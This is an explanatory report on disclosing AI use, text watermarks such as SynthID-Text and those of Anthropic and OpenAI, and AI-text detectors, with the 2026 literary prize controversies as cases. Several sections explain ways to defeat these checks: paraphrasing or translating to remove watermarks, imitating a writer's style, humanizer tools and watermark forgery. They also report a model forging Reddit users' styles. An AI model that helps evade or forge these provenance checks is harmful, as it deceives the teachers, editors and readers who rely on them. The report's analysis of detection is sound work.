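Habit makes people less likely to disclose AI use. The model predicts that people with almost nothing at stake will be roughly indifferent to disclosure, yet most of Draxler and colleagues' participants left the AI out when given a blank author field.

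People may also not know what the rule requires. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. Four major societies in the field also have policies, but none gives specific guidance on what details to disclose.

Finally, d depends on how many other people disclose. When few do, a person who discloses stands out and may look unusually dependent on AI. If nearly everyone disclosed, silence would look more suspicious and an ordinary disclosure would attract little attention. A group can therefore get stuck at a low rate of disclosure even if most of its members would prefer a high one.

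### Graded disclosure statements

Xexéo calls the sentence "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" "often true but weak". It would be accurate whether the author asked a model to fix the commas or to supply an argument, so a reader learns almost nothing from it about whether the author understands the argument.

Graded disclosure addresses this by having authors state what the AI did and how much. Xexéo's basic scheme covers a text's form and how it was generated and evaluated, and an extended version adds intent, control and traceability. Authors can apply the scheme to anything from a whole document to one paragraph. Keeping these aspects separate is useful because they vary independently. For example, a human may have checked an AI-written paragraph line by line, while another paragraph contains no AI-written sentences but relies on an AI's idea that nobody checked.

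Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest grading the need for disclosure by task. They asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary), and used the average ratings to group the tasks into three levels.

| Level | Average rating | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3.5 or more | Generating synthetic data, developing a theoretical model, proposing hypotheses |
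| Recommended | 2.5 to 3.5 | Writing code, drafting parts of a paper, translating it |
| Optional | Below 2.5 | Improving readability, formatting references, suggesting a title |

Their template asks authors to list which mandatory tasks they used AI for and which they didn't, explain how they checked the results, and accept responsibility. They follow it in their own paper, reporting that they used Claude Code to extract disclosure statements faster, checked the code by hand, and didn't use AI to propose hypotheses.

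The three levels work less well for agents, because "drafting parts of a paper" covers both an agent that drafts an entire paper with little supervision and a model that drafts one paragraph under close control. The same respondents thought disclosure more necessary for every phase of research when the human was less involved, by about half a point on average. A good statement would need to cover supervision as well as the task.

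Detailed disclosures may also reduce trust more than brief ones. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), 40 people read news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust and subscriptions. Both disclosures led readers to check sources more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect. Checking sources is a sensible response to learning that AI helped write the news. The study is small, but it suggests that publishers may have the most reason to avoid the disclosures that inform readers best.

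Detailed disclosures can also reveal information unrelated to the quality of the work. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that disclosing AI translation may show reviewers that an author isn't a native English speaker, and suggest hiding that part of the disclosure during review. Using a template doesn't make a disclosure true, even if it is detailed. The template that appeared in 95 ICLR papers contained every detail that most of the surveyed researchers wanted.

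### Substack, LinkedIn and other platforms

Some publishing platforms have started to change these incentives. In 2026, the newsletter platform Substack introduced "Scan for AI text", which uses Pangram to estimate how much of a piece is human-written or AI-assisted, according to McCoubrey's *Enter, the age of provenance*. Writers can also add a "How I make this" statement explaining their use of AI. In the model, the scan raises p. The statement gives writers an obvious place to disclose, which may matter more for those who leave AI out from habit. Substack says it objects to people passing off AI writing as human, not to AI itself.

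Fang and colleagues report that Medium, another publishing platform, penalizes undisclosed AI-generated writing by limiting its distribution and earnings.

LinkedIn's 2026 measure reduces the reach of low-effort AI-generated posts that lack a real perspective, but the company still accepts the use of AI to refine a writer's language. McCoubrey describes the test as whether a post has substance and represents its author's views. If disclosure doesn't affect a post's reach, the measure gives writers no new reason to disclose, and an agent's post that reads as thoughtful and personal may lose no reach.

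## Watermarks in AI-generated text

Unlike a disclosure, a watermark in the AI's choice of words doesn't depend on the submitter's cooperation. A student who pastes a watermarked essay into a word processor copies the watermark too, probably without knowing it.

### How a secret key picks the words

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally determines which one is used.

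To add a watermark, the software replaces the random number used to choose each word with one it computes from a secret key and the few preceding words. This number still looks random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can check for the watermark without the prompt or the model, by recomputing the numbers from the finished text and testing whether the words follow them more closely than would be expected by chance.

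Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, devised an early method of this kind while on leave at OpenAI in 2022. He described the idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and gave the exact rule on the podcast AXRP (2023). The software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. It then picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that word.

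Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key assigns them r values of 0.5 and 0.7. Then "overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.32 and "grey" scores 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the software writes "grey". Different preceding words would give different r values, and "overcast" might then score higher.

The rule preserves the model's probabilities. Picking the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(r)/p. *TextSeal* (2026) proves that this quantity follows an exponential distribution when r is uniformly random. It behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of p. Among several such events, each happens first with a probability proportional to its rate, so the rule picks "overcast" 60% of the time.

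To test a text, someone with the key works out r for each word and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each word adds 1 on average. In marked text, the chosen words tend to have high r values, so the total is higher. The size of the increase depends on how much choice the model had. A word chosen from two equally likely words adds 1.5 on average, and one chosen from four adds 2.08. A word the model was certain to write adds 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text.

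### Why longer texts give stronger evidence

If a model chooses between two equally likely options for half the words in a text and has no choice about the rest, watermarked text has an average score of 1.25 per word. Unmarked text can easily reach that average by chance over a sentence or two, but hardly ever over a page. The last column of this table uses the formula for unmarked text in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023).

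| Words | Average score if unmarked | Average score if marked | Chance that unmarked text scores as high as the marked average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 31 | 11% |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 0.9% |
| 400 | 400 | 500 | About 1 in 600,000 |

Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect a watermark grows in proportion to (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. Halving the entropy quadruples the amount of text needed, while cutting the chance of error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles it.

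This is a big advantage when AI work is rare and the false positive rate has to be very low. In the 400-word example, a threshold that wrongly flags about 1 unmarked text in 11,000 would catch about 84% of marked texts. The tester can also calculate the false positive rate in advance, whereas the makers of a style-based detector have to measure it on samples of human writing and hope that other people write similarly.

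Real text may offer less choice than the example. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for the prototype he and the OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text also uses a secret key and the preceding words, but it picks each token by a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, illustrate it with three rounds:

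1. The software draws eight candidates using the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times.
2. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a 0 or a 1 for the first round. The software pairs the candidates at random, and a 1 beats a 0. Ties are settled at random.
3. The four winners get new 0s and 1s for the second round, and the two winners of that round get new ones for the final.

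Someone with the key can test a text by averaging the 0s and 1s assigned to its tokens across all the rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages higher. Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before, because earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice of tokens. Most of the published experiments used 30 rounds.

With two candidates in each match, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over the random numbers. Using more than two strengthens the watermark but makes the text somewhat worse.

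Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by sending a random share of queries to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot. Across nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences were in the watermarked version's favour, but neither was statistically significant. Human raters who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference. In a separate speed test, watermarking increased the time to generate each token by 0.57%.

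Dathathri and colleagues measured how often the watermark could be found in text from three models much smaller than Gemini, with the false positive rate set at 1%. The Gemini experiment didn't measure this. SynthID-Text beat Aaronson's method on texts of the same length, mainly where the model had little choice of words. But they note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token. Detection may therefore require longer texts from today's leading models than those tests suggest.

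### Which companies mark their text

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. It released its watermarking tool, SynthID-Text, as open-source software that October, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Google DeepMind says the text watermark covers the Gemini app and website, so it is unclear whether agents that other companies build on Gemini produce watermarked text.

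Anthropic announced its own watermark on a help page on 10 August 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reported. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic was responding to an EU requirement to mark AI output, but it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

Users can't turn the watermark off, and some have objected to it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) groups the complaints into four claims: that the watermark harms quality, that it secretly identifies users, that it is easy to remove, and that it is practically impossible to remove. Google's experiments are decent evidence against the first. Anthropic denies the second, but users can't verify this without the key. Either of the last two can be true, depending on how much of the text someone is willing to rewrite.

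Anthropic at first promised marking only for models launched from 2 August, and said older ones would follow. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The marking covers the chat app, Claude Code, and models used through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

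Few recipients can check a text for Anthropic's watermark. The company's detection tool is in private preview, open to eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. A university could apply, but the list doesn't include open-source maintainers.

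Aaronson pointed out that if a provider published its watermark key, anyone could check a text, but a cheat could also keep editing until the test came back negative. People could also write something offensive and add the watermark to make it look like the model's work. Even if the key stayed secret, a detection tool that anyone could query without limit would still let cheats edit their text until it passed.

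OpenAI was still weighing whether to deploy Aaronson's prototype in 2023 and did not announce a text watermark until October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU would carry it within weeks. Developers anywhere can switch it on for some models, but it is off by default. A student in Ohio would therefore normally get an unmarked essay from ChatGPT but a marked one from Claude. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use OpenAI's detector.

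OpenAI calls its method textGrain. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as combining Aaronson's method with another scheme and keeping some of the ordinary randomness in each choice. This makes the output less repetitive but weakens the signal.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a larger gap. The watermark is in the software that picks the words, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Makers of these models can use Google's open-source watermarking code, but they can't easily force their users to. Aaronson considered it an open problem whether someone could bury a watermark in the model itself so that nobody could remove it without retraining.

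Each company also has its own key, so a teacher who wants to know whether any AI wrote an essay would have to run a separate test for each company. With five tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, about 5% of unmarked essays would be wrongly flagged by at least one.

### What survives relaying

Copying and pasting doesn't damage the watermark, because it is in the words. Light editing usually leaves enough of it to detect. In SynthID-Text's published experiments, each token choice depended on the four preceding tokens, so changing one token can spoil its own score and those of the next four. If someone changes 5% of the tokens at random, about 77% of the scores remain intact (0.95^5). If they change 25%, only about 24% do.

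In the 400-word example, the 5% edit would lower the average score of marked text from 500 to 477, which unmarked text reaches about one time in 8,000. The 25% edit would lower it to 424, which unmarked text reaches about 12% of the time. The changes have to be scattered to lower the score this much. A student who completely rewrites one paragraph in four changes as many words as the 25% edit but leaves about three-quarters of the evidence in place.

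In OpenAI's own tests, with a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, according to Rijo. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. Detection was also substantially lower for mathematics, where there is less choice of words.

Fully rewriting a text removes its watermark, and another AI can do the rewriting. Aaronson said he didn't know how to defend against a student who asks for a term paper in French and puts it through Google Translate, or who has a weaker model paraphrase it. Both take a minute or two. Watermarks are therefore much better at catching people who pass on text without much thought than people trying to hide its source.

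Short texts don't contain enough word choices to carry a reliable watermark. The EU's code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*. Many survey answers and most commit messages are shorter than that.

Code is also hard to watermark, because a program may break if the model picks a different symbol. That leaves little room for a watermark outside the comments and a few arbitrary names, and the automatic formatting tools that many projects run on every change could disturb what remains. A ten-line fix for a memory leak will probably carry no detectable watermark, even if Claude Code wrote all of it. The agent's description of the fix is a better place to look for one, if it is long enough, because it is ordinary prose. For most code, a watermark can't replace the co-author line, even though developers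 can switch that line off.

### From "marked" to "AI-written"

A positive test suggests that a particular company's model chose many of the words. It doesn't show whose ideas they express, who asked for them or when. Anthropic says that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

A watermark can mislead a teacher or editor who wants to know who did the thinking. If Claude translates a chemist's Portuguese paper, the whole translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word, though the ideas are the chemist's. A student who takes the ideas from Claude but writes the text without it produces a paper with no watermark.

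Anthropic's help page says that text Claude has proofread can carry the watermark, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the possibility that press releases drafted by people and tidied up by Claude could test positive. Anthropic's longer explanation says that a few corrections to grammar and punctuation may be too little to register. This is plausible because when Claude repeats a writer's sentence, it assigns each next word a probability near 1, and those words score about the same as unmarked text. The risk of a positive result grows as the user asks for more rewording.

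Even a perfect watermark test couldn't show whether an AI wrote an essay from scratch or reworked a student's draft. Suppose 50 students in a large course have Claude write their essays, and another 50 write their own drafts and have Claude rework the prose from start to finish. The test would flag all 100 essays, though Claude wrote only half of them from scratch. This is very useful if the teacher forbids both uses, but a teacher who allows editing needs other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation with the student.

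Someone might also forge a watermark. Researchers at ETH Zurich queried watermarked models until they had learned enough of the pattern to remove it from AI text or add it to human text. United Nations University reports that the researchers succeeded over 80% of the time, for less than $50. Their work is a reason not to treat a positive test as proof, although they presented it in 2024, so it doesn't show that anyone can forge Claude's watermark.

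A negative test is even harder to interpret. The text may come from a person, an open-weight model, a provider whose key the tester lacks, or ChatGPT outside the EU. It may also be too short to test reliably, or someone may have paraphrased it. Suppose half of the essays in a course are AI-written, 40% of those carry a watermark that the teacher can detect, and the false positive rate is 1%. An essay that tests negative still has a 38% chance of being AI-written, which is lower than the 50% before the test but too high to rule out AI use.

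### Signed metadata in files

Images and some other files can carry a more detailed record. C2PA is an open standard for provenance metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside its contents. The record can include which tool made the file and when, and the tool's maker signs the record cryptographically. Anyone with suitable software can then check who signed it without a secret key.

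Claude attaches such a record to supported files, including PNG and JPEG images. Anthropic's free public tool, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads this record. It doesn't check text, so a teacher could use it on a chart in a student's report but not on the paragraphs around it. As with the watermark, a positive result means that Claude made or processed the file, and it might only have converted a person's drawing to another format.

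People often destroy this record by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. People can also strip it deliberately with free software. OpenAI therefore adds a SynthID watermark to the images themselves. The watermark contains less information but is more likely to survive a screenshot. Anthropic describes only the signed record for image files, so a student who pastes a screenshot of Claude's chart into a report loses the record.

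## Detecting AI prose and AI ideas without a watermark

Few teachers or editors can test a text for a watermark, and many AI texts don't carry one. AI-text detectors work from the words alone, so they don't need a secret key or help from the company whose model wrote the text. Their accuracy therefore depends on how closely a text resembles the ones they were trained and tested on.

### Predictability and trained classifiers

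Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run the text through a language model and record the probability the model gave each word before seeing it. Perplexity summarises those probabilities. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n). If every word in a ten-word sentence has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, as if the writer had chosen between two equally likely words each time. If two of the ten words instead have a probability of 1%, the perplexity rises to about 4.4.

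Some detectors measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Low perplexity suggests AI, because models tend to write words to which other models assign high probability. These detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the unpredictability varies across the text, because people are more inclined to mix plain sentences with odd ones. The commercial detector GPTZero relies on both measures, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. But people write predictable prose too, and a standard cover letter may have low perplexity whoever wrote it.

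Other detectors, including Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers. Their makers train a neural network on many human and AI texts to tell the two apart, without specifying which features to use. Pangram's makers also use "hard-negative mining", in which they search for human texts that the network wrongly flags as AI and train it further on those.

Either kind of detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text.

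### Plain prompts and imitation

Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, written by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists before ChatGPT's release. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote 297 passages from basic prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". For another 297, the models were given five passages by one of the 99 writers and told to imitate that writer's style.

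| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| AI passages missed, basic prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| AI passages missed, imitating a scientist | 25 of 99 (25%) | 24 of 99 (24%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

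The detectors made almost no errors on plain AI text, so the common belief that they barely work is out of date. They also flagged none of the 495 human-written passages, but that result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. The real uncertainty is a little larger, because the passages came from only 99 people. If 1% of a university's essays were AI-made and a detector caught 90% of them, a false positive rate of 0.6% would make only about 60% of its flags correct.

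Imitating an author's style made AI text much harder to detect, especially in scientific writing. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Gemini wrote in an author's style. Scientific prose is probably harder to classify because its conventions leave less room for people and models to differ. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts from Pangram and GPTZero as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%, and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

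It takes little skill to evade detection by having an AI agent imitate a student's old essays. Many students have five of them on their laptops, and an agent with access to the files could find and read them itself. Imitation wouldn't remove a watermark, though.

### Short texts and rewritten texts

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran a larger test on everyday writing, including product reviews, news, blogs, résumés and novels. They matched 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with AI passages from each of four models. With every detector's threshold set at 0.5, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. An open-source classifier trained on text from GPT-2, a much older model, wrongly flagged 95%. It also caught nearly all of the AI text, so a high detection rate is not evidence that a detector is accurate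 unless its false positive rate is also low.

At the same threshold, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.ai missed 2.7% of the passages by Gemini 2.0 Flash but 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. A detector's average accuracy can therefore hide a serious weakness on one company's model.

Short texts are harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was mostly zero but reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and GPTZero's reached 3.3%. Originality.ai did not score some of these passages.

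Jabarian and Imas also put every AI passage through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to look human. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones, while GPTZero missed half or more in most genres. So a student who has a second AI rewrite an essay may destroy its watermark without fooling a good classifier, because the rewrite is still AI prose.

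They suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can accept, then compare how much AI text each detector misses under that cap. This is sensible because the same raw score can mean different things for different kinds of text. In their data, the threshold that best separated human from AI text for Pangram was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. They report that Pangram missed only about 1% of most models' text under their strictest cap, 1 false positive in 10,000. But with only 1,992 human passages, meeting that cap just means flagging none of them, which isn't enough to establish a false positive rate that low.

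### Non-native English writers

In 2023, a Stanford researcher found that many detectors consistently misclassified non-native English writing as AI-generated. This is probably because people writing in a second language tend to use common words and set phrases more often, which gives their text low perplexity, meaning that a model can easily predict it.

*False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (Za'rour and Altakhaineh, 2026) tested a simulated detector on manuscripts by one second-language author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. The simulated detector looked for five signs of predictability, including low perplexity and formulaic language. One version flagged 62% of the manuscripts, and another, which required at least three of the signs together, flagged 38%. The study covered a single author with a history of being flagged and tested no commercial detector,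 so these figures aren't error rates for non-native writers in general.

The evidence on newer classifiers is more reassuring. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that the 2023 Stanford study predates Pangram, and that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English. The Stanford finding is therefore a good reason to distrust old or purely perplexity-based detectors, but less reason to distrust Pangram. However, Epoch AI's passages came from well-known writers, so we can infer little from its clean result about a first-year student writing in a third language.

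A detector that works as designed can also harm non-native writers, who have more reason to ask an AI to correct their English. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human essays in one collection after a model had made only minor corrections. (Pangram sorts text into human, AI-assisted and AI, which the researchers reduced to two categories.) A teacher who treats such a flag as proof that a student didn't write the essay will wrong some students who only used AI to fix their grammar.

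Bias can also come from the choice of whom to check. If a detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 people in every group, but suspicious readers scan one group's work ten times as often, that group will face ten times as many false accusations. NPR reports that the writers accused in 2026's literary prize scandals were all nonwhite. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize for African Writing, calls this racism. Detector error rates can't show whether she is right, because they don't measure whose work gets scanned.

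### Four combinations of ideas and prose

The detectors so far judge who wrote the words. Many recipients care at least as much about who had the ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation, and its prose as the words used to say it. Either can come from a person or a model:

- Human ideas in human prose, such as an essay written without AI.
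- Human ideas in AI prose, such as a chemist's paper that a model translated into English.
- AI ideas in human prose, such as an essay that a student wrote unaided around a chatbot's thesis and arguments.
- AI ideas in AI prose, such as an essay that an agent produced from a one-sentence request.

A case from August 2026 shows why an editor might want to distinguish AI prose from AI ideas. Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and he replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the article as Druckenmiller's own argument and genuine opinion. A prose detector's result doesn't affect that defence, because AI could have written the words even if the argument was Druckenmiller's.

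### IdeaLens

IdeaLens is a detector that tries to judge the ideas alone. Nobody has a large collection of documents labelled by who thought of their contents, so Rajendhran and colleagues took a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as human or AI. They assumed that in most of these documents the ideas and the words had the same source.

They then had a model reduce each document to an outline, in which each item pairs a role, such as "evaluation", with a brief description of the content. A model paraphrased these outlines to remove leftover wording. They trained a classifier to predict Pangram's label from the outline. Since the original words were gone, the classifier had to rely on differences in what the documents said. For comparison, they trained ProseLens, the same classifier with the same labels, on the full text.

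In one test, researchers had a model write new versions of human-written web documents from prompts that included increasing amounts of the human's plan. When the prompt gave only the topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the results as having AI ideas. When it contained a full outline of the human document, IdeaLens flagged 6.8%, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4%. IdeaLens's rate fell most steeply when the prompts began to include content as well as structure. When the outlines came from AI texts instead, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% of the documents, so a detailed prompt alone wasn't enough to lower the rate.

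The TwiceTold collection covers the reverse case, AI ideas in human prose. Seventeen computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote its 50 stories, in person to reduce the chance that they would use AI. Each story followed an outline of a 500-word story by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the writers never saw the full original. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the human-written stories as having AI ideas, while Pangram 4 flagged 8% and ProseLens flagged none.

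This is the best evidence so far that ideas can leave a trace after a person has replaced every word, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% detection rate runs from 54% to 79%. The writers also followed a complete AI plan. IdeaLens would probably do worse on an essay by a student who took only a thesis from a chatbot and worked out the rest. The 16 stories it missed generally added new events or details of the imagined world, and 12 of them used speculative or fantasy elements. IdeaLens flagged only 6% of the same stories when the researchers gave it the full text instead of an outline.

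In IdeaLens's predictions, Rajendhran and colleagues found that AI ideas more often contained details that could apply to anything, such as a speaker's "premium audio fidelity", made claims that went beyond the evidence, and left out drawbacks. Human ideas more often included a detail that mattered to the conclusion, such as a camera's battery hatch that can't open while the camera is on a tripod. These tendencies don't reliably show whether an idea came from AI, because a vague student could plausibly write the first kind and a careful AI user could ask for the second.

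IdeaLens gave Druckenmiller's article a 98.3% probability of having AI-generated ideas, above its threshold of 86.3%. The researchers say that this prediction is not direct evidence of how he wrote it. They also say in their ethics statement that nobody should treat IdeaLens's output alone as conclusive evidence of AI use. Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process either, such as chat logs, so readers can't tell whose argument it was.

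### General-purpose models as detectors

A person may no longer need a specialised detector to identify AI prose and AI ideas. In *Frontier models need only one text* (1 December 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave general-purpose language models a single document and asked who had supplied its ideas and who had written its prose. The models had no web access and saw no other writing by the author. The table shows how often two specialised detectors and Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate of the general-purpose models, were right on a sample of 860 documents.

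| Ideas | Prose | Pangram 4.1 on prose | Fable 5.2 on prose | IdeaLens on ideas | Fable 5.2 on ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI | Human | 96% | 100% | 68% | 98% |
| AI | AI | 96.5% | 96.5% | 83.8% | 89.2% |
| Human | AI | Not scored | 81.2% | 93.4% | 99.3% |

Fable 5.2 scored lowest, at 81.2%, on human ideas in AI prose, partly because of how the researchers defined AI prose. They counted any human text that had passed through a model, and the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of only 2% of the words. They didn't score Pangram on these documents because it defines AI editing differently.

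The 98% for AI ideas in human prose comes from human-written stories in TwiceTold. Other leading models did much worse on these stories, with Claude Opus 5.5 right about the ideas in 64% of cases and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. Because the results vary so much and come from so few stories, a teacher shouldn't assume that any given chatbot can recognise borrowed ideas.

False positives were very rare in English. Of 9,687 documents that the researchers were confident people had written, Pangram 4.1 flagged none for AI prose and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Both detectors caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, though some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written.

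General models have quickly become better at detecting AI prose and ideas. In the 860-document sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged both the ideas and the prose 27% of the time. The figure was 59% for GPT-5.2, from 2025, and is about 91% for the best current models. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 at Pangram's standard price.

Bradley Emi, one of the study's authors, works at Pangram Labs, which also donated credits for the research. Another author works at Google DeepMind. The main finding hardly favours Pangram, since it suggests customers could get similar accuracy for less than a tenth of the price. The connection matters more where the researchers used Pangram's labels as the standard, as they did for the recent news articles, because that comparison can't reveal mistakes that Pangram and the other models share. Epoch AI also found very low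 false positive rates for Pangram, as did Jabarian and Imas, and this makes the overall result more credible.

Unlike Pangram, a general model can give reasons and quote the passages it relied on, which gives an editor something specific to ask the writer about. But a fluent explanation can support a wrong verdict. Opus 5.5's accuracy on the prose of AI-written texts with human ideas fell from 80% to 35% when it argued that a text must be older than language models because of a date in it.

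### Naming the lab or the person

Desai and colleagues also generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked models which company's model had written each text. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies. It named the exact version for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

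The strongest detectors mistakenly attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance. Detectors that identify a text as Claude's may therefore be recognizing a style that several models share, and their results are weaker evidence of the source than a match with Anthropic's secret key.

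The same models could often name a human author. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, although nobody had ever published the reviews or their authors' names. An editor could use this ability to check whether a submission reads like its named author's writing, but only if that person's writing is already very familiar to the model. Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar, a group that would include most students.

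Checking submissions this way could also backfire. Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of Reddit users whom it rated as familiar and could identify from their real comments. For 45% of these users, it later attributed at least one of the imitations to the user. A model that can recognize a writer's work may therefore also be able to forge it. Such checks would also weaken the anonymity that reviewers and whistleblowers depend on.

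### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Scroll.in reports that the writer and researcher Nabeel Qureshi pointed to passages he considered typical of ChatGPT. Pangram's analysis of every winning story since 2012 then flagged Nazir's story and two others for at least some AI use, according to Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026). *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and Desai and colleagues say the magazine was widely mocked for it.

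Farook (2026) says in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that all of the shortlisted writers told the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, that they had not used AI. One of them, Sharon Aruparayil, whose story Pangram had classified as partly AI-generated, said in The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* that it "had only human hands and eyes on it".

The foundation spent a month interviewing the winners and examining their working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It ran no detectors, citing concerns about consent and ownership of unpublished work. On 22 June it announced it was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories (Farook, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, 2026). Nazir later won the overall prize from 7,806 entries, and *Granta* ended its partnership with the competition (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026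 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026).

In November, the Caine Prize cleared the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza of allegations that he used AI to write "The Blue Fighter", after interviews and an analysis of his drafts' metadata (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). *The Atlantic* had reported that Pangram flagged almost the whole story, but Kundizeza denied using AI. NPR adds that the investigators traced 27 hours of work on the story.

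The people who cleared the two writers had seen evidence that no detector uses. Neither prize's announcement reproduced the drafts, so outsiders can't repeat the check. They could rely on Pangram's average error rate instead, but nobody knows whether that rate holds for this kind of fiction. Error rates can differ greatly between genres. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of Epoch AI's human-written fiction but only 1% of its human-written blogs and scientific writing.

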